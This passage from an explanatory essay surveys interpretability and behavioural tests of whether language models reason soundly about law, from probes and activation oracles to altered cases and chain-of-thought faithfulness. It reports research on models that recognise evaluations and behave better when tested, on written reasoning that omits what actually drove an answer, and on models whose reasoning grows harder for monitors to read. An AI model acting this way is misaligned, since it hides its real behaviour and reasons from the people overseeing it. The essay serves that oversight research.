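In the other extension, the oracle lens, a trained model proposes ten short phrases for an activation instead of drawing on a list. The method then checks how well the phrases' directions add up to the activation. For Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for 31 per cent of the rescaled variation on average. In the blackmail scenario, they included "expose his affair and". Phrases like this could indicate who did what to whom, though at most positions they only predict the next few words of the text.

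With thousands of words and dozens of layers to choose from, a researcher can easily find something that looks like legal reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the lens to look for unstated awareness of being tested. It took its range of layers from the earlier work so that its own labels could not influence the choice. A legal study should likewise choose its layers and the words for each factor before anyone looks at the results.

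### Descriptions in whole sentences

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers introduced the method in December 2025. They train the oracle on activations paired with questions and known answers, then ask it about new activations in ordinary language. For example, a lawyer could ask the oracle "Who paid the engineer?" while the other model processes *Pell v. Dorn*. The lawyer couldn't get that answer from a word list.

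The oracle's own abilities make its answers hard to interpret. It may answer "the defendant" just because defendants in trade-secret cases often hire the plaintiff's staff. It can also infer a fact that the original model never computed, as a powerful probe can. Reversing the parties' roles in the text and asking again would at least rule out the first explanation.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need no question and no labelled answers. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone:

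*h* → description → *ĥ*

Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*. A sparse autoencoder also learns to reconstruct its input, but it does so from a list of feature values instead of text.

A false description can still produce a good reconstruction. For example, the first model might write "an engineer holding a gauge" whenever a product can be reverse engineered, and the second might learn to turn that phrase into the right activation. The reconstruction would then be excellent even if the case involved no gauge. Gurnee and colleagues point to this risk, which arises because the two models train together and can adapt to each other. In their oracle lens, the part that turns phrases into directions stays fixed while the other part learns. They expect this to reduce false descriptions, but the reconstructions are less accurate.

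The main tests of natural language autoencoders looked for signs that a model knew it was being tested but did not say so. In one check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look like real use, and the signs became rarer but did not disappear. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the checks with a simple score based on how strongly the Jacobian lens showed the words "fictional" and "simulation". The score fell on all 11 sets of rewritten prompts, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

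The two methods also tended to pick out the same positions. In transcripts of Opus 4.6, the autoencoder flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions, and the lens score separated these from 594 others with an AUC of 0.853. Nanda counts this as some support for both methods, but notes that both rely on how the model represents its vocabulary, so their results would overlap to some extent anyway.

A direct comparison shows how hard disagreements are to settle. An AI investigator used either the autoencoder or the lens to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented in six transcripts. It did about equally well with either tool on four transcripts. On the other two, it scored 10.0 and 9.9 out of 10 with the autoencoder, and 4.5 and 6.0 with the lens.

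However, the "correct" answers came from the autoencoder study. In one transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. In the autoencoder's description, the model represented the user as Russian from the start, before the word "vodka". The lens showed nothing about Russia at that point. The lens may have missed a concept that the model represented, or the autoencoder may have produced a plausible explanation for the Russian reply. An intervention with the usual controls could help decide between these possibilities. If removing the supposed "Russian user" representation from the early part of the message made the model reply in English, the autoencoder's description would be much more credible.

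## Testing reasoning from altered cases and written explanations

Some tests of a model's reasoning need little or no access to its activations, so many of them work on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot inspect. For example, a researcher can change one fact in *Pell v. Dorn* and compare the model's answers, or read the reasons the model writes before it answers.

Changing a fact in a case intervenes on the text instead of the activations. If the answer changes when Dorn measures a valve instead of bribing the engineer, the model must have represented that difference somehow. If the answer stays the same, someone who sees only the answers can't tell whether the model represented the change but gave it no weight, or didn't represent it at all.

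### Interactions between phrases

Instead of changing facts, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, hid them. They measured how much each phrase in a case description, alone or together with others, raised or lowered a model's score for its judgment. If the judgment is a single token with probability *p*, the score is

*v* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The score is 0 at a probability of 50 per cent and positive at higher probabilities. For longer judgments, the score is the sum of the tokens' scores.

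Suppose researchers ask a model whether Dorn misappropriated a trade secret, and they can hide two phrases from it, "bribed an engineer" and "kept the drawings in a safe".

| Visible phrases | Score for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Neither | −2 |
| Bribe only | −1 |
| Safe only | −1.5 |
| Both | 2 |

The bribe alone adds 1 and the safe alone adds 0.5. If these effects simply added up, the score with both phrases would be −0.5. It is actually 2, so the combination contributes another 2.5. This is the interaction between the two phrases:

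*I*(bribe, safe) = *v*(both) − *v*(bribe) − *v*(safe) + *v*(neither) = 2 + 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 2.5

In general, an AND interaction is the part of the score that appears only when every phrase in a set is visible and that no smaller set accounts for. A single phrase counts as a set of one. For a set *S*, researchers add up the scores for all its subsets *T*, with alternating signs:

*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *v*(*T*)

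Interactions can show whether a model requires both a secret and improper means or adds up their separate effects, which a single attribution graph cannot show. If the model requires both, the interaction between the phrases about the bribe and the safe should be large, and the effect of each phrase alone should be small. If it adds up their effects, the interaction should be near zero.

The method also allows OR interactions, which contribute when at least one phrase in a set is visible. Suppose a bribe or a theft alone raises the score by 3, and both together also raise it by 3. Three AND interactions can represent this (+3 for the bribe, +3 for the theft and −3 for the pair), as can a single OR interaction of +3. Chen and colleagues divide the score between the two types to make the total strength of the interactions as small as possible.

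### Correct judgments with unsound patterns

Two senior legal experts chose ten informative phrases in each case, which gives 1,024 combinations of visible and hidden phrases. To hide a phrase, the researchers replaced the embedding of each of its tokens with a fixed, learned vector. They needed access to the model's inputs and output probabilities, but not to its intermediate activations.

A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then labelled each phrase, by majority vote, as relevant to the judgment, irrelevant, or forbidden. Forbidden phrases usually described someone else's conduct. A formula used these labels to classify the interactions. An AND interaction is sound if it includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The sound part of an OR interaction is the proportion of its phrases that are relevant.

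Chen and colleagues tested two general models with 14 billion parameters and two smaller legal models, SaulLM-7B and BAI-Law-13B, on 100 cases per task. They report that over half of the interactions were unsound, even where the judgment was correct.

In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, causing a slight injury. Bob then hit Charlie with a shovel and killed him. SaulLM correctly judged that Andy had committed assault, but only 41.5 per cent of its interaction strength was sound. BAI-Law also gave a correct judgment, with 44.5 per cent sound. The table shows how some single phrases affected SaulLM's score for Andy's assault.

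| Phrase | Whose conduct | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | Andy | 0.47 |
| "bit" | Andy | 0.33 |
| "with a shovel" | Bob | 0.93 |
| "injuring" | Bob | 0.19 |
| "death" | Bob | −1.04 |

Bob's shovel contributed about twice as much to the score for Andy's assault as the injury Andy caused. In *Pell v. Dorn*, a similar model might count a third company's bribe against Dorn.

The share of sound interactions probably overstates the problem, though, because it ignores plus and minus signs. For example, "with a shovel" and "death" add 1.97 to the unsound total despite almost cancelling out. More than 60 per cent of the effects cancelled in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. We should expect some cancellation when a model weighs factors that favour opposite sides, although Chen and colleagues interpret this result as a sign of noise and ambiguity.

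A forbidden phrase can also be legitimately useful. A careful lawyer would use the fact that Bob struck the fatal blow to rule out a homicide charge against Andy. The researchers never hid the two men's names, so their method doesn't directly test whether the model connected the shovel with Bob. Swapping the names would be a better test.

The study's strongest evidence of bad reasoning comes from a simpler change, to the victim's job. Two men with a knife rob a victim on a dark road, and SaulLM has to name the crime. It answered "robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "not mentioned" when the victim was a volunteer or a programmer. The victim's job has no bearing on whether this was robbery, so the model was using a fact it should have ignored.

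The interactions do not explain this error well. Chen and colleagues point to a combination of the victim's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings", whose effect fell from 0.22 for the judge to 0.06 for the volunteer. The formula classifies this combination as *sound* because "belongings" is a relevant phrase. For the programmer, the effect was 0.22, the same as for the judge, but the answer still changed. The overall share of sound interactions did not reveal the error either, as it was 82.6 per cent for the lawyer and 82.9 per cent for the programmer. One likely reason is that the analysis covers only the score for "robbery", while the answer also depends on the score for "not mentioned".

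Chen and colleagues prove that the interactions reproduce the model's score for all 1,024 versions of a case, and they treat this as a guarantee of faithfulness. But the method has at least as many adjustable numbers as scores to reproduce, so it could match any set of scores. The finding that only about 0.5 per cent of the interactions had a noticeable effect is more informative. It still depends partly on the method, because the researchers trained the phrase-hiding vector to make the interactions as few as possible.

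Most of the strength lay in single phrases and small groups, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence against long chains of reasoning. However, their formula scores the judgment as the first words after the prompt, so one of the general models, a reasoning model, could not write out its steps first.

This method can show that a judgment depended on a phrase. It can also give evidence that the judgment shouldn't have depended on it, as when the phrase states the victim's occupation. It reveals less about which concepts the model used. Hiding "could take the valve apart" doesn't necessarily remove F16, since the model might infer the same fact from "anyone can buy the valve". Researchers would need to examine activations to find out whether the shovel affected the verdict through a representation of what Bob did or through a general impression of violence.

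### Unfamiliar rules

A model can also respond correctly to altered facts because they were in its training data. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments in which a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. In one, an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes violates the rule's wording but not its purpose. Earlier studies found that models applied such rules very much as people do, but the test questions were already on the open web.

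In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker used the fact that US states often answer the same legal question differently. For example, most states enforce a reasonable agreement not to join a competitor, but California generally does not. Common rules presumably appear more often in training data than rare ones, and a rule the researchers invent should not appear at all.

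The tests covered damages, hearsay and agreements not to compete, with 8 to 12 sets of facts in each area. Each prompt contained an instruction to act as a legal expert answering an exam question, followed by a rule and a set of facts. The rule was one that most states follow, one that few follow, or one that none follows. The facts were straightforward, and the outcome depended on which rule applied. Since the prompt contained the rule, the model did not have to remember any law. If it simply applied the given rule, it should have been about equally accurate with all three kinds.

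Doyle and Tucker found that models did best with majority rules, less well with invented ones, and worst with minority rules. Familiarity alone doesn't explain this order, because the invented rules should then have come last. They suggest that a common rule can interfere with a rare rule that contradicts it.

It is less clear why there would be less interference with invented rules. They may have been easier to state or to apply. Researchers could check this by presenting the same minority rule once as the law of a real state and once as the law of an invented one. The sample is also small, with only 8 to 12 sets of facts in an area, so one wrong answer changes a model's accuracy by about 8 to 13 percentage points.

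*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) provides similar evidence from tests of whether models could predict a hidden clause in a contract. When the researchers changed the contract so that the hidden clause reversed a legal or market default, accuracy settled near 60 per cent. In one contract about bottles, the hidden clause let the manufacturer charge the market price or the replacement cost. The models overwhelmingly chose the contract price, which appeared prominently elsewhere in the document. People with legal training were also drawn to the standard term.

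For a familiar contingency agreement, the models were just as accurate without the contract's text, so a correct answer there is no evidence that a model used it. A probe that does no better than a word count has the same problem.

Replacing the rule in *Pell v. Dorn* with an unusual one would make a good test. Researchers could tell the model that, in an invented state, information open to reverse engineering is never a trade secret. A model that applies this rule should find for Dorn despite the bribe. If the model still finds for Pell, it may be following the more common rule from memory.

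This kind of test provides better evidence that F16 is *rightly used* than a high AUC does, because the correct answer depends on what the rule says about F16. But a wrong answer could mean either that the model misunderstood the rare rule or that it understood the rule and then fell back on the common one. Internal methods could distinguish these explanations. Interference from the common rule would be the better explanation if suppressing that rule's representation made the model more accurate with the rare rule, and suppressing unrelated directions of the same size did not.

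### Changes that should not matter

Researchers can also change something that has no legal significance and check whether the answer stays the same. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) asked 15 models about 138 invented disputes over insurance contracts and varied the form of the question. It concluded that the models' interpretations were unstable and out of step with human judgments.

*Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested constitutional reasoning in 19 models. Across 196,000 evaluations, the models were right less than 70 per cent of the time, and logically irrelevant features of the arguments heavily influenced their answers. Some moderately sized models that answer directly did better than open reasoning models, which write out their steps first. The models included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

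If rewording a question reverses the model's answer, the model is not applying the legal standard consistently. An unchanged answer is less informative, because a model that always finds for the plaintiff also gives the same answer under any wording. Researchers therefore need to test changes that should alter the answer as well as changes that should not.

### Whether the written reasons name the cause

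Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it names what actually produced the answer.

Models may learn unfaithful explanations from their training texts. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which compares language models with human judges, notes that models learn from judicial opinions, in which judges do not always give their real reasons.

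To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Anthropic used six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent.

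Both models date from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that earlier studies covered only two to four models each, and it extends the hint test to several families of open models. It also describes older experiments in which researchers cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied widely between tasks, so a result from mathematics may not apply to law.

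For *Pell v. Dorn*, a researcher could add "The senior partner thinks Dorn wins" to the prompt. If the model then switches its answer from Pell to Dorn and writes an explanation about reverse engineering that doesn't mention the partner, this is good evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, provided that the model rarely switches when asked the original question again. This test can't show how the suggestion led to the reasoning, but an attribution graph did show this for Claude 3.5 Haiku when it worked backwards from a user's suggested answer.

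Hint tests are better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones, because a model's explanation might include the partner's opinion and still omit some other influence that nobody planted. Similarly, if F16 is discussed in a chain of thought, the concept must be present in some form, but the model may not have used it to reach the verdict.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two properties that people could mistake for faithfulness. Legibility means a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage means the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer. A legal opinion could score well on both and still give reasons the model did not use.

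Some written reasoning doesn't support its own conclusion. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared models' legal reasoning with the results of a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical formulas. Every model it tested gave some answers that looked like formal logic, although the model had not carried out the reasoning and its conclusions contradicted the solver's. Models also overlooked constraints in the formulas. A solver can expose a flaw in the justification by showing that the conclusion doesn't follow from the stated premises, but it cannot show what caused the model to reach that conclusion.

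### Replacing one sentence at a time

If a model writes 25 sentences before its verdict, researchers can test which of them affect the verdict by replacing them one at a time. They keep the text before a chosen sentence, have the model write a different sentence in its place, and let it continue to a verdict. They run both the original and the replacements many times because the model's word choices are partly random. If 80 of 100 continuations end in acquittal with the original sentence and only 30 of 100 do with replacements, the sentence had a large effect.

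JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied this method to criminal cases in a five-day student project for ARENA, an AI safety training programme. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 92 cases and resampled the 18 that were ambiguous, meaning that a model reached each verdict at least three times in ten attempts. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama did the main reasoning, with 100 continuations per case.

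Replacing some sentences changed the results by 40 to 100 percentage points, while replacing others made little difference. In the influential sentences, the model mostly recalled facts of the case. In an earlier study of mathematical reasoning, the influential sentences were usually ones where a model planned its approach or reconsidered a step. The students suspect that legal cases require less planning and more fact-gathering.

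In one case, police found 47 grams of cocaine in Steven Brooks's apartment, along with items that suggested he was selling it. Brooks claimed the cocaine was for his own use and that he had bought in bulk for a discount. To track how a smaller 8-billion-parameter model's verdict changed as it reasoned, the students inserted "VERDICT:" after each sentence of its reasoning and compared its scores for "innocent" and "guilty". The scores shifted sharply towards "guilty" after a sentence about the large quantity, then back towards neutral after one about Brooks's innocent explanation for his scale and bags. In some cases, the leading verdict changed partway through, and large shifts occurred even in the final sentences.

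The students see these swings as a sign that, at least in some cases, the model is really deliberating rather than rationalising an early decision. This is plausible, but a model that only reacts to the last thing it has read would produce similar swings. Inserting "VERDICT:" also forces an answer when the model might not have favoured either side.

The experiments with removed sentences were less revealing. When the students removed a fact from the indictment, it mainly affected sentences that repeated that fact. One sentence seemed to influence one that came 16 sentences later, but the two shared much of their wording, so the model may just have been copying.

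The Brooks case also shows that a sentence in the model's reasoning can have an effect even if it misstates the law. Under the law stated in the indictment, possessing more than 28 grams creates a rebuttable presumption of intent to distribute, so the court assumes intent unless Brooks counters it. The model instead described 28 grams as the threshold for "rebutting the claim of personal use". It later leaned towards "innocent", partly because the prosecution had no evidence of actual sales. An acquittal might be defensible, since the prosecution must still prove guilt in a criminal trial, but the model misstated the presumption, and the resampling test cannot detect that error.

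Another legal problem is the verdict "innocent", which the students used instead of "not guilty" because it is a single token. A court can find someone not guilty because the evidence is too weak, without deciding that the person is innocent. A model that takes the word literally would apply the wrong standard of proof.

They also trained probes to predict the 8-billion-parameter model's leaning from its activations, using sentences from 16 cases. In one comparison, the best probe, which uses attention to combine information across tokens, predicted this leaning correctly for 95 per cent of sentences in new cases, compared with 72 per cent for a linear probe. Another type was right for only 24 per cent, apparently because it nearly always gave the same answer. If so, always giving the opposite answer would have been right about 76 per cent of the time, more often than the linear probe.

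The attention probe's result is therefore evidence that the leaning is present in the activations before anyone asks for a verdict. It doesn't show which facts produced the leaning. The probes also did poorly or unevenly on other kinds of judgment. Resampling supports the claim that the model used a written sentence, or something that followed from it, to reach its verdict. Neither test can show that the model used a fact rightly, particularly in cases chosen because the right answer was unclear.

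The students found little overlap between the sentences that different methods marked as important. But they used different models for some of the methods, which could explain the disagreement.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

These tests are less informative when a model does its reasoning before it starts to write. JeaniceK and colleagues mention another study in which probes predicted a model's final answer before it wrote any of its chain of thought. If a model's verdict that Dorn is liable is fixed before it writes its opinion, replacing the sentences in that opinion may not change the verdict.

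The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage that produces a base model.

The written reasoning is still useful for catching misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading it can be far more effective than watching only what a model does and says. But OpenAI's documentation for its Astra model, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' chains of thought did.

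A lawyer therefore can't assume that the senior partner's opinion had no influence just because the chain of thought never mentions it. The lawyer could test for influence by removing the opinion from the prompt and asking again, which works however little the model writes. If the verdict changed, researchers would need to examine the activations to find out whether the opinion had altered how the model weighed the bribe and the reverse engineering, or had made it adopt the partner's answer without weighing them.

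## Where the kinds of evidence disagree

A probe can find F16 in a model even when removing F16 doesn't change the model's verdict, and a model can discuss reverse engineering in its opinion when a different fact determined the verdict. Such results conflict only if someone treats them as evidence for the same claim. For each kind of evidence, the table lists the strongest of the three claims it can support and its typical false positive.

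| Evidence | Strongest claim | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Present | The probe detects typical wording |
| Jacobian lens or description of an activation | Present | A word appears because of the general topic |
| Ablation or steering | Used | The change disrupts the model in general |
| Patching | Used | The new activation opens a pathway that real texts leave idle |
| Attribution graph with interventions | Used | The replacement model takes a different route from the original |
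| Altered facts or rules | Used, and partly rightly used | The model remembers the answer from its training texts |
| Chain of thought | Present | The model states a reason that did not affect its verdict |

Altered cases get furthest because the researcher works out beforehand what the law requires. No measurement of activations can supply that standard.

### Conflicts between methods

Researchers often find a concept in a model's activations, change it, and see no effect. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept writing Spanish after researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. One possible reason is that another part of the model can produce the same behavior.

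Suppose two attention heads each carry F16 to the position where the model answers, and either one is enough. Switching off one head at a time never changes the verdict, so a researcher who does only that will conclude that the model doesn't use F16. The verdict changes only when both heads are off. With ten candidate heads, there are 45 pairs to try, and the redundancy might involve three heads instead of two.

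Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found signs of such backups in 270 small models trained to classify strings of brackets. They forced every attention head to spread its attention evenly over the preceding text. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 per cent on average on the kind of string the models had trained on. The same change often had a large effect on an unfamiliar kind, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). They suggest that backups compensate for the missing attention patterns on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. An ablation tested only on textbook trade-secret cases could therefore miss a component that the model relies on in an unusual dispute.

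Patching can produce the opposite error by activating a hidden pathway like those that Liu and Chen built. Consider two numbers in a model's activation. The first is 1 if anyone could take the valve apart and 0 otherwise, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every real text, but later layers would make the model answer "Dorn" if it rose above 0.4. This model does not use F16. A researcher patches along the direction (0.71, 0.71) from a case with F16, where the activation is (1, 0), into a case without it, where the activation is (0, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5), and the model answers "Dorn".

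A probe along the same direction also separates the two cases perfectly, so the probe and the intervention agree, but both are misleading. Researchers can detect the problem by patching the whole activation, which has no effect because it changes only the first number. They should therefore be suspicious when patching part of an activation works better than patching all of it.

Makelov and colleagues warned about these dormant pathways in 2023. The developers of distributed alignment search (DAS) replied that its explanations still let researchers predict and control a model, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). That is a fair defence of DAS as a tool for control, but it doesn't help a lawyer who wants to know what determined the model's decision in *Pell v. Dorn* when nobody had intervened on the model.

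### One behaviour, many explanations

Even if every intervention is sound, the results may fit more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to list a large share of the candidate explanations. The task was to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could test whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and output 1 if both conditions hold. It could instead test whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either condition holds.

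In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, researchers found 85 parts that give all the right answers on their own. They then looked for logical operations that fit what the neurons in each part did, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per part, or 45,543 in total. They also started from candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to find neurons that match each algorithm's steps. With only two candidates, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

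The problem worsened as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. When the search started from parts of the network, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. When the search started from algorithms, the median rose from 8 to 3,700, and under 2 per cent of networks had exactly one perfect match.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement for two reasons. They count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, although a network with a backup does contain it twice. They also include parts of the network that give the right answers when run alone, even though the whole network may not rely on them. Neither reason fully explains how two different algorithms can pass every interchange test in the same six neurons. Researchers rely on that test to tell whether a model first decides if Dorn used improper means or checks for bribery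 and theft separately.

The main assumption is that studying these networks helps us understand language models, which are vastly larger and learn many tasks at once. Learning more tasks might force a network to use its parts more efficiently. The number of explanations did fall when Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several tasks together, though the decline was no longer clear beyond four tasks. But they also found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks has to show why.

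Researchers could choose the simplest of several competing explanations, but it is hard to justify dismissing an algorithm because it needs one more neuron than its rival. A stricter rule would require every explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Researchers could also be pragmatic and accept several explanations as long as each is useful. Physicists can do this with two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities, because both predict the same result for every possible experiment. Two explanations of a model's verdicts, however, may agree on every case a researcher has tested and still disagree on new ones.

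### Mappings that fit any network

An interchange intervention needs a mapping between the steps of an algorithm and the activations of a model. DAS allows only linear mappings, which amount to choosing new axes for the activation. Since models represent some things as circles or spirals, a researcher might reasonably want a more flexible mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. With no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

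- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the network's layers.
- The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the proof works because an activation that is unique to its input identifies that input. A flexible enough mapping can therefore act as a lookup table. It identifies the input, finds the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and selects an activation that makes the network give the same answer. The researcher then attributes the algorithm to the network, although the mapping did the computation.

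Sutter and colleagues tried this on sentences in which two people, say Juana and Kristi, find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, who should be Juana. The algorithm determines whether the giver was named first or second and outputs the other name. On Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, a flexible mapping reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy. It also worked, though less accurately, on trained models too small to have learned the task. These networks do not meet the last of the five conditions, so the problem extends beyond the cases the proof covers.

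Linear mappings gave more plausible results. In a model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task and became nearly perfect only at the end of training.

The strongest reply to the theorem is that it guarantees only that a mapping exists. Researchers still have to learn the mapping from a sample, and it may not work outside that sample. When Sutter and colleagues tested the mango mapping on names that were not in its training data, it failed. In another task, training never produced a good mapping for one of three algorithms, and accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. They attributed this to a mapping that was still too inflexible.

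The theorem doesn't apply if researchers allow only linear mappings, but the result then depends on an assumption about how the model stores the variable, which is part of what they wanted to find out. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so they too may perform part of the computation. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case.

Anyone who claims that a model computes "improper means" should repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights, where it should fail. They should also test the mapping on companies, products and kinds of wrongdoing not used in the search. The factor probes need similar care, because a plain word count scored about as well.

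### Predicting unseen cases

If two explanations fit all the evidence so far, the natural next step is to find an input for which they predict different results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a model might track a person's gender directly or use the person's profession as a stand-in. Both explanations are reproducible, so researchers can only tell which one to act on by testing their different predictions on unfamiliar data.

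The same kind of test can distinguish the two readings of F16, the factor that a product can be reverse engineered. If the model is less likely to find for Pell when F16 is present, it may be treating F16 as weakening the claim to a secret or as excusing the bribe. To find out which, we can add to every case a statement that both sides accept the dimensions were a trade secret. If F16 matters only for secrecy, adding or removing it should then no longer affect the verdict, but F16 will still help Dorn if the model treats it as an excuse.

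*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether knowing a model's mechanism helps predict its mistakes. The researchers used Llama 3 8B Instruct and five tasks. In one, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits, and earlier research had located the part of the activation that carries the intermediate result. In a method they call counterfactual simulation, they copied this part from the model's run on a new prompt into its runs on several old prompts that it had answered correctly. If the model then gave the answers predicted by the algorithm it was thought to use, they inferred that it had computed the intermediate result properly on the new prompt and predicted that it would answer that prompt correctly.

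They then changed details that should not matter, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which lowered the model's accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent. Counterfactual simulation separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.86. The model's confidence and an ordinary probe on the prompt's last token each reached at most 0.63. On a task like the mango sentences, with names from another language, counterfactual simulation reached 0.997 and confidence at most 0.77. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in 8 of 10 such tests.

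Counterfactual simulation did less well where nobody had a good account of the mechanism. One of the five tasks was a set of multiple-choice questions ranging from international law to abstract algebra. Because the questions shared nothing but their format, the researchers could only describe how the model picks an option. On unaltered questions, confidence predicted errors slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.81 against 0.79). Legal verdicts are in the same position for now, since no one has verified an algorithm for them.

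Huang and colleagues also found representations in early layers that passed the interchange test but predicted mistakes poorly. They suspect that the model computes these representations easily whether or not it answers correctly. A model could likewise detect every time that a valve can be reverse engineered, and make all its errors later, when it decides what follows from that.

Li and colleagues asked which of two rules a model had learned. Their models had to accept or reject strings of brackets. A model could check either that there were as many opening as closing brackets or that the brackets nested properly. The training strings satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could classify them all correctly using either rule. A string such as "())(" satisfies only the first rule, because it has two brackets of each kind but its third bracket closes nothing.

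Before testing the models on any such strings, the researchers looked for attention heads that reliably tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models with these heads were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. The researchers then disabled the heads' attention patterns. In models with one type of head, performance on the nesting rule fell, as one would expect. In models with another type, which was an equally good sign that a model had learned nesting, performance improved because those heads had been interfering with the rule.

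A few of the smallest models followed neither rule on the new strings and instead judged each string by its first bracket. They did not use this shortcut on the training strings, where it would have failed on half of the invalid ones. Good performance on familiar cases therefore does not show what rule a model will use on unfamiliar ones.

Huang and colleagues predicted which answers of a single model would be right, and their best predictors were features that affect the answer. Li and colleagues compared hundreds of models to find signs that correlated with a rule, and one useful predictor worked against the answer. These findings need not conflict, because a feature can predict an outcome without causing it. Li and colleagues' approach is hard to apply in law because finding such a correlation requires many models trained on the same task, and a lawyer usually has one.

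*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tests this kind of prediction on much harder material. Entrants receive an olympiad mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. They have to predict whether the model will still answer most of the changed versions correctly, and they may use its activations, weights or outputs. The organisers planned for about 240 test items from 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models.

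The AIMO Interpretability Challenge organisers tested two methods on one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the last input token was correct at most 58 per cent of the time, and a classifier that used the model's uncertainty as it reasoned was correct 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The margins of error overlap, but so far there is no sign that reading activations works better than a much simpler signal. The competition ran from July to 25 October 2026, and its website lists a workshop for 11 December. The organisers had published no results by the first week of December.

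### Two leading teams change course

Partly because of problems like these, two of the best-known interpretability teams changed their aims. On 1 December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for the real goal. The paper also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or reading the chain of thought, and designing new ones only if those fail.

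One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had spent months making them reconstruct activations more accurately without learning whether this made them useful. Only practical tests, such as the one on harmful requests, showed that clearly. Another reason was a success at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's standard tests because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

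In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda stresses how crude this method was. The researchers took the difference between activations on prompts describing a test and prompts describing a real user, and the field's long effort at complete understanding contributed nothing. The example is a persuasive case for simple tools, but it also shows their limits. The subtraction reveals that the model's good behaviour depended on something along that direction, but not how the model recognised a test or what it did with that information.

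In the podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". The team's own post is milder. The team writes that near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach, but does not rule out success with more time and investment, or ask others to stop.

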